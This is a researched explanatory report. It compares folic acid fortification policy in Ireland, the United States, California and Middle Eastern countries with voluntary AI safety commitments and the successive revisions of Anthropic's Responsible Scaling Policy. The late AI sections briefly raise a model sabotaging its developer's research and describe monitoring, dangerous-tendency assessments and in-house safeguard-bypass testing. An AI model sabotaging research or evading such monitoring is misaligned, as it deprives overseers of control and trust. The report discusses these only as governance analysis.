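By 2016 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland had concluded that voluntary fortification was less effective than a mandate. It estimated that existing voluntary fortification lowered the risk of defects by 11 to 14 percent, and that a mandate giving women about 150 micrograms a day could prevent about 30 percent of cases, or roughly 24 a year.

The government still moved slowly. A Department of Health committee recommended in 2019 that it consider fortification. In September 2023, two senior clinicians wrote to the chief medical officer that the failure to fortify was "more than a missed opportunity, it is a tragedy" (Reilly, 2024, *Failure to progress folic acid fortification ‘a tragedy’, clinicians warned CMO*). One complication was that Ireland had no national flour mills, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament.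 Ireland buys up to 70 percent of its flour from the United Kingdom.

In July 2026 the Irish government opened a consultation, which ran until 5 October, on requiring folic acid in non-wholemeal flour. A steering group was due to give the minister a wider strategy by the end of the year, covering flour, supplements and better counting of neural tube defects, according to the Medical Independent's *Reducing the incidence of NTDs in Ireland*.

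British flour will bring folic acid into Ireland without an Irish law. The United Kingdom supplies 70 percent of Ireland's flour. If it supplies the same share of non-wholemeal flour, Ireland will get about 70 percent of the folic acid that its own mandate at the same dose would deliver. But Irish bakers can still buy unfortified flour elsewhere, so this supply is no more secure than the fortified bread and milk that Ireland relied on in 2009.

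## Mandates that miss people: corn flour in the United States and weak enforcement elsewhere

The American mandate has a larger gap than the British one. Since 1998 the United States has required folic acid in enriched grain products, but the rule leaves out corn masa flour, the lime-treated corn flour used in tortillas, tamales and pupusas, which many Hispanic families eat every day. A mandate can also fail for the foods it covers if mills ignore it and nobody enforces it.

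### The American mandate of 1998

The American folic acid rule covers only grain foods sold as "enriched". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes legal definitions of staple foods, and since 1941 it has had a separate one for enriched flour, which must contain set amounts of iron and several B vitamins. In 1996 the FDA added folic acid to its definitions of enriched grain foods, at 140 micrograms per 100 grams, effective in 1998. Producers may still sell plain flour without it. Moraga Franco and Greenthal (2023) therefore argue in *Failure to Fortify* that the United States has no true mandate. They wrote for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that campaigns for fortification.

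The rule reached most of the market because enrichment was already normal. By mid-1942, bakers were enriching about three quarters of American white bread. Moraga Franco and Greenthal found folic acid in 79 percent of refined wheat flours and 85 percent of wheat tortillas on sale between 2018 and 2022. The FDA rejected a purely voluntary approach in 1996 because women's folate intake would barely rise if few producers took part.

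Williams, Mai and colleagues (2015), in *Updated Estimates of Neural Tube Defects Prevented by Mandatory Folic Acid Fortification*, compared 1995–96 with 1999–2011 using 19 American birth-defect registries and found that the rate of neural tube defects fell by 28 percent. The rate fell by 35 percent, from 10.7 to 7.0 per 10,000 births, in the eight registries that also looked for cases diagnosed before birth, including pregnancies that ended in termination. It fell by 21 percent in the other eleven. Williams and colleagues used the eight fuller registries to estimate that about 1,326 babies a year are born without a defect they would otherwise have had, with a margin of error from 1,122 to 1,531.

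The baseline covers only two years, and there was no comparison group without fortification. But the rate dropped between 1995–96 and 1999–2000 and then stayed roughly level for a decade, whereas a decline that began before fortification would probably have continued. Over the same period as the drop, the share of people with too little folate in their blood serum fell from 30 percent to under 1 percent. Defects fell by about twice the 14 percent that Australia recorded, perhaps because Australian manufacturers had already been fortifying some foods for over a decade when the mandate there began.

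### Why masa was missing, and how much it matters

The FDA based the 1998 rule on its existing definitions of enriched foods, which did not include one for masa. Moraga Franco and Greenthal think the FDA had no definition for masa partly because it was not an American staple when the agency wrote them. Hispanic people made up 1.4 percent of the U.S. population in 1940 and 18.7 percent in 2020.

Neural tube defects became rarer in every ethnic group after 1998, but Hispanic women still had the highest rate. From 2016 to 2020, according to CSPI figures in Greenthal (2026), *Corn masa fortification*, spina bifida affected 4.2 of every 10,000 Hispanic births, compared with 1.9 to 3.7 in other groups, and anencephaly affected 2.3, compared with 1.8 to 2.0. According to Sosland, in *Pressure mounts to ensure masa foods are fortified with folic acid*, spina bifida was 14 percent more common among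 Hispanic than white Americans, and anencephaly 34 percent more common. The national gap is smaller than the twofold risk that news reports often cite, though state data support that figure for California.

Unfortified masa is probably not the main cause of this gap. Hispanic adults get slightly more folic acid from food than white adults, 163 micrograms a day compared with 155. They get less from vitamin pills, an average of 88 micrograms a day compared with 151. A variant of the MTHFR gene that lowers blood folate is also more common among Mexican Americans. Greenthal cites interviews suggesting that religious belief makes some Hispanic women less likely to end an affected pregnancy, which would raise the number of affected births.

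Fortifying masa would therefore make up for a shortage that has other causes. CDC researchers estimated that it would prevent about 40 cases a year, 30 of spina bifida (6 percent of the Hispanic total) and 10 of anencephaly (4 percent). That is far fewer than the 1,326 that Williams and colleagues credit to the main mandate. The benefit would go mostly to the women whom advice reaches least. Another model predicted that median folic acid intake would rise by 30.5 percent among less assimilated Mexican American women, who tend to speak Spanish at home, eat more masa and take fewer supplements, and by 8.3 percent among the more assimilated.

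### Permission to fortify, from 2016

In 2012 a coalition asked the FDA to let producers add folic acid to masa flour. The coalition included medical charities, the Latino civil rights group now called UnidosUS, and Gruma, the largest masa flour producer in the United States. Walmart supported the request. The coalition asked for permission rather than a new definition of "enriched" masa flour because getting permission was quicker and cheaper. The FDA agreed in 2016 and allowed up to 0.7 milligrams per pound, about 154 micrograms per 100 grams, but set no minimum.

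Several surveys then counted how many products contained folic acid:

| Survey | Masa flours with folic acid | Corn tortillas with folic acid |
|---|---|---|
| 11 Atlanta shops, December 2017 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 21 |
| CSPI, national database, 2018–22 | 8 of 59 | 0 of 476 |
| Food Fortification Initiative, 90 shops in Texas and California, 2023–24 | 21 of 45 | 1 of 167 |
| CSPI, national database, January–October 2025 | not surveyed | 7 of 33 |

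The rise in flour looks better than it was, because few people make tortillas from a bag. The Food Fortification Initiative (2024) estimated that shop-bought bags of flour account for less than 7 percent of American masa. In a presentation on the tortilla industry's website, the Initiative's director, Montgomery, put the share of all American masa that contained folic acid at 5.8 percent by weight. Labels on the main fortified flours work out at about 0.6 milligrams per pound. If the FDA's limit of 0.7 counts as the intended dose, the delivered share was

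0.058 × (0.6 / 0.7) = 0.05

People who ate masa were getting only about a twentieth of the folic acid they could have been getting. Some of that may have come from Mexico's mandate, which has required folic acid in masa flour since 2008. Every fortified bag in the Initiative's survey that named a place of production was made in Mexico.

The FDA had expected voluntary fortification of corn masa flour to raise the median folic acid intake of Mexican American women of childbearing age from 164 to 206 micrograms a day. Among Hispanic women it was 161 in 2017–18. *Impact of Voluntary Folic Acid Fortification of Corn Masa Flour* (Wang, Rose and colleagues, 2021) found no change in the folate in Hispanic women's red blood cells. *The impact of voluntary folate fortification of corn masa flour* compared birth defect rates after 2016 with a forecast based on earlier years, and found no significant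 difference in mainly Hispanic areas. So little fortified masa was on sale that neither study could test whether folic acid in masa works, but both are evidence that permission alone did not get it to people.

In an informal trade association poll, producers gave several reasons for not adding folic acid. One ground its own corn and could not convert the FDA's limit for dry flour into a dose for wet dough. Another could not get fortified masa from its supplier. Others worried about product quality, new labels, and customers who like short ingredient lists. Cost was a weaker reason, since Sosland puts the folic acid at less than half of 1 percent of the price of masa.

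None of this explains the behaviour of the two companies that had backed the petition. In CSPI's first survey, five of Gruma's ten masa flours contained folic acid, but none of its tortillas did. Gruma told CSPI that it expected all its main corn tortillas to contain folic acid by the end of 2024. None of Walmart's 19 masa products contained any, and the company did not answer CSPI's emails.

Gruma has largely kept its promise. Its Mission brand began fortifying tortillas in 2024, and Gruma told the Associated Press that 97 percent of its American retail sales now include folic acid (Aleccia and Taxin, 2026, *Corn tortillas in California now must contain folic acid*). Walmart has also added folic acid to its own-brand tortillas. Gruma made its promise before CSPI published the first survey in February 2023. California passed its law in September 2024, so the law cannot have prompted the promise,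 although it may have encouraged Gruma to keep it. Two federal measures in 2024, a meeting with the industry and a change to the list of foods that low-income mothers can buy with government help, also encouraged fortification.

The change came mostly from large companies. Gruma's brands have about 41 percent of the American tortilla market, so its decision to fortify increased coverage more than seven years of permission to fortify had. Six of the seven fortified tortillas in the 2025 survey came from Gruma or Walmart. In March 2026 Greenthal checked the websites of the 19 companies that had no fortified tortillas in that survey. Eleven listed ingredients, and one of those had started adding folic acid. Jim Kabbani, the head of the Tortilla Industry Association, expects the rest to follow as more states pass laws.

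### California's law and the states that followed

California's bill passed its final votes by 77 to 0 and 33 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB1830*, 2024). Its sponsor, the physician Joaquin Arambula, wanted to reach women before they knew they were pregnant. About 28 percent of Latinas in the state had taken folic acid in the month before pregnancy, compared with 46 percent of white women (CalMatters, 2024).

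Since January 2026, California has required masa flour made, sold or used as an ingredient in the state to contain 0.7 milligrams of folic acid per pound. This is also the federal maximum, so millers must aim for that amount, with some tolerance for normal variation. Breaking the state's food law is a crime, according to CalMatters' *AB 1830* (2024).

The law has large exceptions, which the California Department of Public Health's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Assembly Bill (AB) 1830* sets out:

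- Masa that producers make straight from wet, ground corn "may" contain 0.4 milligrams per pound but does not have to.
- Snack foods are exempt.
- Home food businesses, restaurants and similar kitchens, and the firms that supply them, may use unfortified flour.
- Grocery shops may sell unfortified flour if they also stock the fortified kind.

The first exception matters most, because producers make about half of American masa products from wet dough. The Associated Press headline that corn tortillas in California now must contain folic acid is true only of tortillas made from masa flour. Voluntary fortification also missed wet masa. All seven fortified tortillas in CSPI's 2025 survey listed masa flour as an ingredient, and none of the 22 products that listed other forms of corn contained folic acid. Small makers would be the hardest to include. The Food Fortification Initiative telephoned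 19 of them in Texas and California, and 12 made their own masa from whole corn. Some may not have the equipment to mix in a tiny dose evenly.

Sosland, who edits the trade magazine *Milling & Baking News*, supports fortifying masa but calls state mandates perhaps the least desirable way for millers to do it. He thinks California's law fails to treat competitors equally, since it puts masa makers in the state at a disadvantage and exempts the snack companies that use most of the wet masa. The first complaint is only partly right. Outside companies must also fortify the flour they sell in California, so Californian mills are at a disadvantage only on what they sell elsewhere. The second complaint is stronger, and it supports a wider mandate.

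The loudest opposition came from the federal government. In December 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the law "insanity" and said that it targeted poor people and communities of colour. He also repeated a claim that folic acid endangers people with variants of the MTHFR gene. The CDC, which is part of his department, says that these people can process folic acid. They have 8 to 16 percent less folate in their blood than others with the same intake, so they have more reason to eat fortified food. Greenthal worries that claims like Kennedy's will put shoppers off fortified food and lead federal agencies to stop encouraging it.

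It is too early to say how well producers are complying. The health department's guidance includes no inspection results, so the evidence comes from Gruma's statements and from ingredient lists. These suggest that the big brands comply and that many smaller tortilla makers do not fortify, often because the law does not require it.

Other states have followed. Alabama passed a law that was due to take effect in June 2026. *New ingredient mandated for Latin American kitchen, restaurant plates in NJ* (Sundaram, 2026) reported that New Jersey's governor signed one on 28 September 2026 that took effect immediately. It requires 0.7 milligrams of folic acid per pound of masa flour and 0.4 per pound of dough, which closes the wet masa gap, though it too exempts snacks. The dough requirement may conflict with federal rules, which expressly allow folic acid only in masa flour. In March, Greenthal had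 asked the FDA to promise not to act against producers who add it to wet masa. Florida, Georgia, Oklahoma, Oregon and New York have also considered bills.

EWG's *Adding folic acid to food can save newborn babies* (2026), from an environmental campaign group, argues that the FRESH Act, a bill in Congress that food companies support, could block the state laws. A single national rule would give Sosland his level playing field. It would help the women who eat masa only if Congress or the FDA also required folic acid, and the FDA has shown no sign of doing so. UnidosUS petitioned the agency again in April 2024, arguing that too few producers were fortifying voluntarily (UnidosUS, 2024).

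### Laws that do not reach the flour

American millers mostly followed the 1998 rule where it applied. In many poorer countries, the law applies broadly, but compliance is weak. Coverage there also depends on how many households eat the food and how much of it is made in factories. If 90 percent of households in a hypothetical country eat wheat flour, industrial mills grind 60 percent of it, and the mills properly fortify half of that, then about 27 percent of households get properly fortified flour (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5).

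*Mandatory food fortification in the eastern Mediterranean region* (Roozen, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives some of these figures for the countries from Morocco to Pakistan. Morocco mills all its flour industrially and decided in 2001 to fortify it, but only 27 percent is fortified. Iraq also mills all its flour industrially, in 300 mills. It is listed among the countries that add iron and folic acid, yet none of its flour contains them. Oman, which has two industrial mills, fortifies 89 percent of its flour, and Kuwait's single mill covers the whole country.

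Pakistan has both weak enforcement and narrow coverage. It has about 1,080 mills but no national standard for fortified flour. Industrial mills grind 32 percent of the wheat, and 5 percent of flour is reported as fortified. If that 5 percent refers only to industrial flour, as the Food Fortification Initiative's figures usually do, less than 2 percent of the country's flour is fortified. Even perfect enforcement at the industrial mills would miss about two thirds of the wheat.

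The structure of the industry seems to matter more here than the law. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar do not require fortification, but mills there fortify more than half of the flour, at least about twice Morocco's share. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers few countries and the Gulf states are rich, but it fits the earlier evidence from countries with very few mills.

Oman made fortification compulsory in 1996, when one company supplied more than 80 percent of the country's flour. By 2004, 81 percent of households had fortified flour or foods made with it. This is good evidence that fortification reached most households, but weaker evidence of how much folic acid people got, because the company fortified only white flour, and 60 percent of its output was coarser flour. Roozen and colleagues cite an estimate that fortification would raise average folic acid intake from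 123 to 489 micrograms a day. At the legal dose of 1.5 milligrams per kilogram, that increase would require about 244 grams of fortified flour a day. By their own consumption figures, Omanis ate under 140 grams, so the true gain was probably much smaller.

Mexico has a mandate, but researchers from Columbia University and Mexico's National Institute of Public Health found that enforcement had lagged, CalMatters reported. Small producers are the least likely to comply. Even so, tortillas are the largest single source of folic acid in the Mexican diet. Because large companies sell so much of the flour, Mexico's patchily enforced mandate still delivered far more folic acid than eight years of merely allowing fortification did in the United States.

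### Why inspection fails, and what helps

A mill that skips fortification saves money every day but risks a penalty only when an inspector visits. Moraga Franco and Greenthal cite a cost of about 50 cents to fortify a ton of American flour with folic acid, so a mill grinding 100 tons a day would save about $18,000 a year by leaving it out. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching the mill each year, the fine would have to exceed about $36,000 to make cheating unprofitable. A village mill grinding one ton a day saves less than $200 a year, so a small fine would deter it, but sending an inspector and testing a sample could easily cost more than the mill saves. Inspecting a thousand such mills would take a large budget and cover only a small amount of flour.

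Limits in laboratory testing also make enforcement harder. The Food Fortification Initiative sent flour from its American survey to an accredited laboratory, whose test could not distinguish added folic acid from the folate that corn naturally contains. Natural folate averages 0.029 milligrams per 100 grams, roughly a fifth of the intended dose. A reading of 0.12 milligrams is 80 percent of the standard, but the miller may have added only 60 percent. Such a test can clearly show whether a miller added no folic acid, but it is a weak basis for fining one who added too little. A country without such a laboratory has to send its samples abroad or trust the millers' records.

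Enforcement can also hurt officials politically before any benefit appears. Closing a mill can raise the price of bread within days, while nobody can identify a particular child who would have had spina bifida without fortification. Roozen and colleagues found that birth-defect records in the region were too incomplete to measure most programmes' results, so a minister who lets enforcement lapse is unlikely to face evidence of the harm.

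The easiest remedy is to check the supply where it passes through the fewest places. An inspector who visits two mills in Oman has covered nearly all the flour in the country, whereas sampling shops would take hundreds of visits. Where flour arrives by ship, inspectors can check it at the port. Many countries also import the vitamin powder that mills mix into flour, and in some the health ministry imports it. Without any laboratory tests, officials can divide the amount imported by the legal dose to find the most flour that mills could have fortified that year. If that is a quarter of national production, at least three quarters of the flour broke the rule.

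Iran's regular tests of salt in shops and homes show that inspection further down the supply chain can also work when a government pays for it. Publishing results is cheaper. CSPI had no power to inspect anyone, but it could name Gruma and Walmart because American law requires companies to list added vitamins on the label. Those labels were reliable. The Food Fortification Initiative tested bags that listed folic acid, and every one did contain some. Publicity has less effect on a small tortilla maker little known outside its own city, and in a country where people buy flour loose from a sack, there may be no label.

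## The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024: what was promised and what was kept

AI companies made a first set of promises to the White House in 2023 and a second at a summit in Seoul in 2024, where they committed to publish safety frameworks. Most of these promises concern work inside the companies, so outsiders have had to judge them largely by what the companies choose to publish. Since the Seoul summit, Anthropic has rewritten its framework so that its strictest promise depends on what its rivals do.

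### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, bringing the total to fifteen, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promised to:

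1. have their own staff and outside experts red-team new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
2. work toward sharing information about such dangers with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them;
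6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses are inappropriate;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of the eight pledges requires a company to hold back a model. A company could test a model, find it dangerous, report the result and release the model anyway without breaking any of them. Some are also loosely worded. The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information, and to "commit generally" to protecting children and privacy.

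The model-specific promises covered few models. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so a company still catching up with the leaders had made no such promise about its next model. The September version applied only to models more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced one. Under either version, a company could release a smaller or cheaper model without red-teaming it. The promises also covered only the companies that signed, and no Chinese company did.

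The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the promises had no fixed expiry date. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments. The wording also presents them as a stopgap until there is a law, much like the New Zealand bakers' code, which lapsed when the folic acid mandate began.

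### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into security practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. A company met an indicator if the researchers found evidence of it in material the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

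The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months earlier. Scores on individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public safety information with government | 2 |
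| Red-team for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its models can do, which also helps sell them, but few could show that they had done the work customers never see. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, and both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models.

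Securing model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators. Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92 percent, but half of the companies got full marks only because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent.

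The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0 percent on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group already did. The individual scores support this, and the gap probably has more to do with the kind of company than with the date of signing. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37 percent, about the same as the weakest September signatories. The other six July signatories had the six highest scores, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. Some of the September signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights had little to do with their business.

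### What the scores leave out

A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have done the work without publishing anything. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to report publicly. Companies also have good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights, so their security is probably better than the 17 percent score suggests. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the low scores on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, because a reward works only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average was 34 percent.

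Points could also be too easy to earn. A yes-or-no scale gives a thorough red-teaming exercise and a superficial one the same score. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse images there. The researchers used only what the companies had published about themselves, not leaks or press reports. This is like judging bread by its label, and in Ireland the labels were sometimes wrong.

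The 53 percent is therefore a poor estimate of dose, the share of the promised work that the companies did. It also cannot show what the promises achieved, because companies may have done much of this work without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it.

One promise from the same period was easier to check because it involved giving a government body access to models. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When the magazine asked the British government when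 it would push for mandatory commitments, the government replied that the new agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves".

### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

The promises that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 went further, and the signatories came from more countries. They included Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The British government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025.

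Each signatory had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would measure its models' risks and at what threshold it would stop. The White House commitments had contained no stopping condition or deadline.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, so two companies could both keep the commitments while accepting very different levels of risk. New Zealand's bakers, by contrast, had agreed on one target dose, so an auditor could compare every loaf with the same number.

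The leading developers had started before Seoul. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) claims that it encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. For these companies, the Seoul promise mostly confirmed what they were already doing.

Independent assessments have been critical, and one framework received only half marks even for a clearly stated halt. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of medical devices, and considers AI companies' voluntary commitments the weakest design.

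Rost judges accountability by whether outsiders can see what an organisation does, whether some body can make it justify its conduct, and whether that body can impose consequences. The FDA does well on all three because it reviews devices before sale and can order recalls. A published safety framework helps outsiders see what a company does, but under a purely voluntary system nobody outside the company can impose consequences. Rost made all the ratings himself and describes his conclusions as hypotheses. He also notes that the companies' commitments govern the most capable systems in the sample, so his comparison cannot separate weaknesses in the commitments' design from the difficulty of overseeing such systems.

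### How Anthropic rewrote its framework

Anthropic keeps older versions of its policy online, many with the changes marked, so it is easy to see how its promises changed. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes eight revisions in less than three years. The main changes were:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months instead of three between full assessments; replaces tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is below the danger threshold |
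| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before reaching it |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires security that can stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Makes the promise to hold back dangerous models depend on rivals; adds regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI-accelerated research; adds that Anthropic may pause even when not committed to |
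| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's oversight trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the research threshold again; requires sharing full risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, notably the risk reports and the trust's new powers, but many of the others gave Anthropic more leeway. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The timing of version 2.2 was awkward because it made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3. Anthropic said that the main danger at that level was many people misusing the model, and that the few employees who could steal it added little to the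 risk.

There is also evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. To meet ASL-3, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop them and that the cost was reasonable. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards exist and it had promised them in advance. Some other companies have since added similar filters.

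The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the strictest safeguards in the second group and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

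Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their safeguards before going on. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. In other cases, the policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing."

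The commitments that remain unconditional are more modest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists the main ones. Anthropic will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Once its models could commit serious sabotage, it will report on their capabilities and its monitoring. If AI dramatically accelerates research, the company will pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, though it describes these goals as public targets and not hard commitments.

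### The argument over the rewrite

Anthropic defended the change by saying that its old promise had become hard to keep. Its thresholds had turned out to be vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

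Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would be unable to do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

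The critics included Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's defenders could answer that earlier versions of the policy had reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes difficult to keep. Anthropic also conceded that when it withdrew the promise, the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others press on, had not yet arisen.

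The dispute is about how much good one company can do by acting alone. A mill that fortifies alone still protects the people who eat its flour, so the benefit grows roughly with its market share. Some AI risks are different, because a terrorist who cannot get help from a careful company's model can turn to a careless company's. In that case Anthropic is right that its restraint adds little safety. But the argument is weaker for dangers that arise inside a single company, such as a model that sabotages its developer's research, because a company that pauses removes its own contribution to that risk whatever its competitors do.

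### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

The new policy faced a real test nine months later. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold reflects a concern that AI could speed up its own development so much that other dangers appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

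Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect AI progress at twice both the rate it would have without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without such help. In the second case, automated research must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

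Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company meets this part of the test if it achieves that gain in one year, so doubling each researcher's productivity might not be enough.

Anthropic had come close to the threshold months earlier. In its August risk report, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although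 it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. It considered the public report an understatement. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it yet.

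METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that the report's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

Anthropic had also redefined the threshold while approaching it. On 8 July it specified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI, reasoning that such a trend might continue instead of speeding up. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The change may have been made in good faith, but a food company could not rewrite the legal dose a week before an inspection.

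Anthropic based the decision it announced in November on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on any existing model. The day before the announcement, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and written in the documentation that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Relying on expected progress is a cautious way to apply a threshold, since measurements of progress lag behind the research that produced it. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, Anthropic had admitted that it had previously identified such an acceleration only after it had happened.

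But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which spans the threshold.

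### What the policy then required

Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company instead plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by AI systems;
- assess its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, partly by studying their internal workings;
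- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws;
- report on its progress, with a review by at least one independent expert.

Anthropic had already reported meeting one of these goals, the one for finding weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties run between April and September. The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

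The announcement's other effects are less clear. The policy requires a full outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold, and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. The two promises to delay development use the same definition. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold through its expected progress but that its newest model had not, so it could argue that none of these rules applies yet. In the prospectus it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications". The policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, so the next one could come as late as February 2027.

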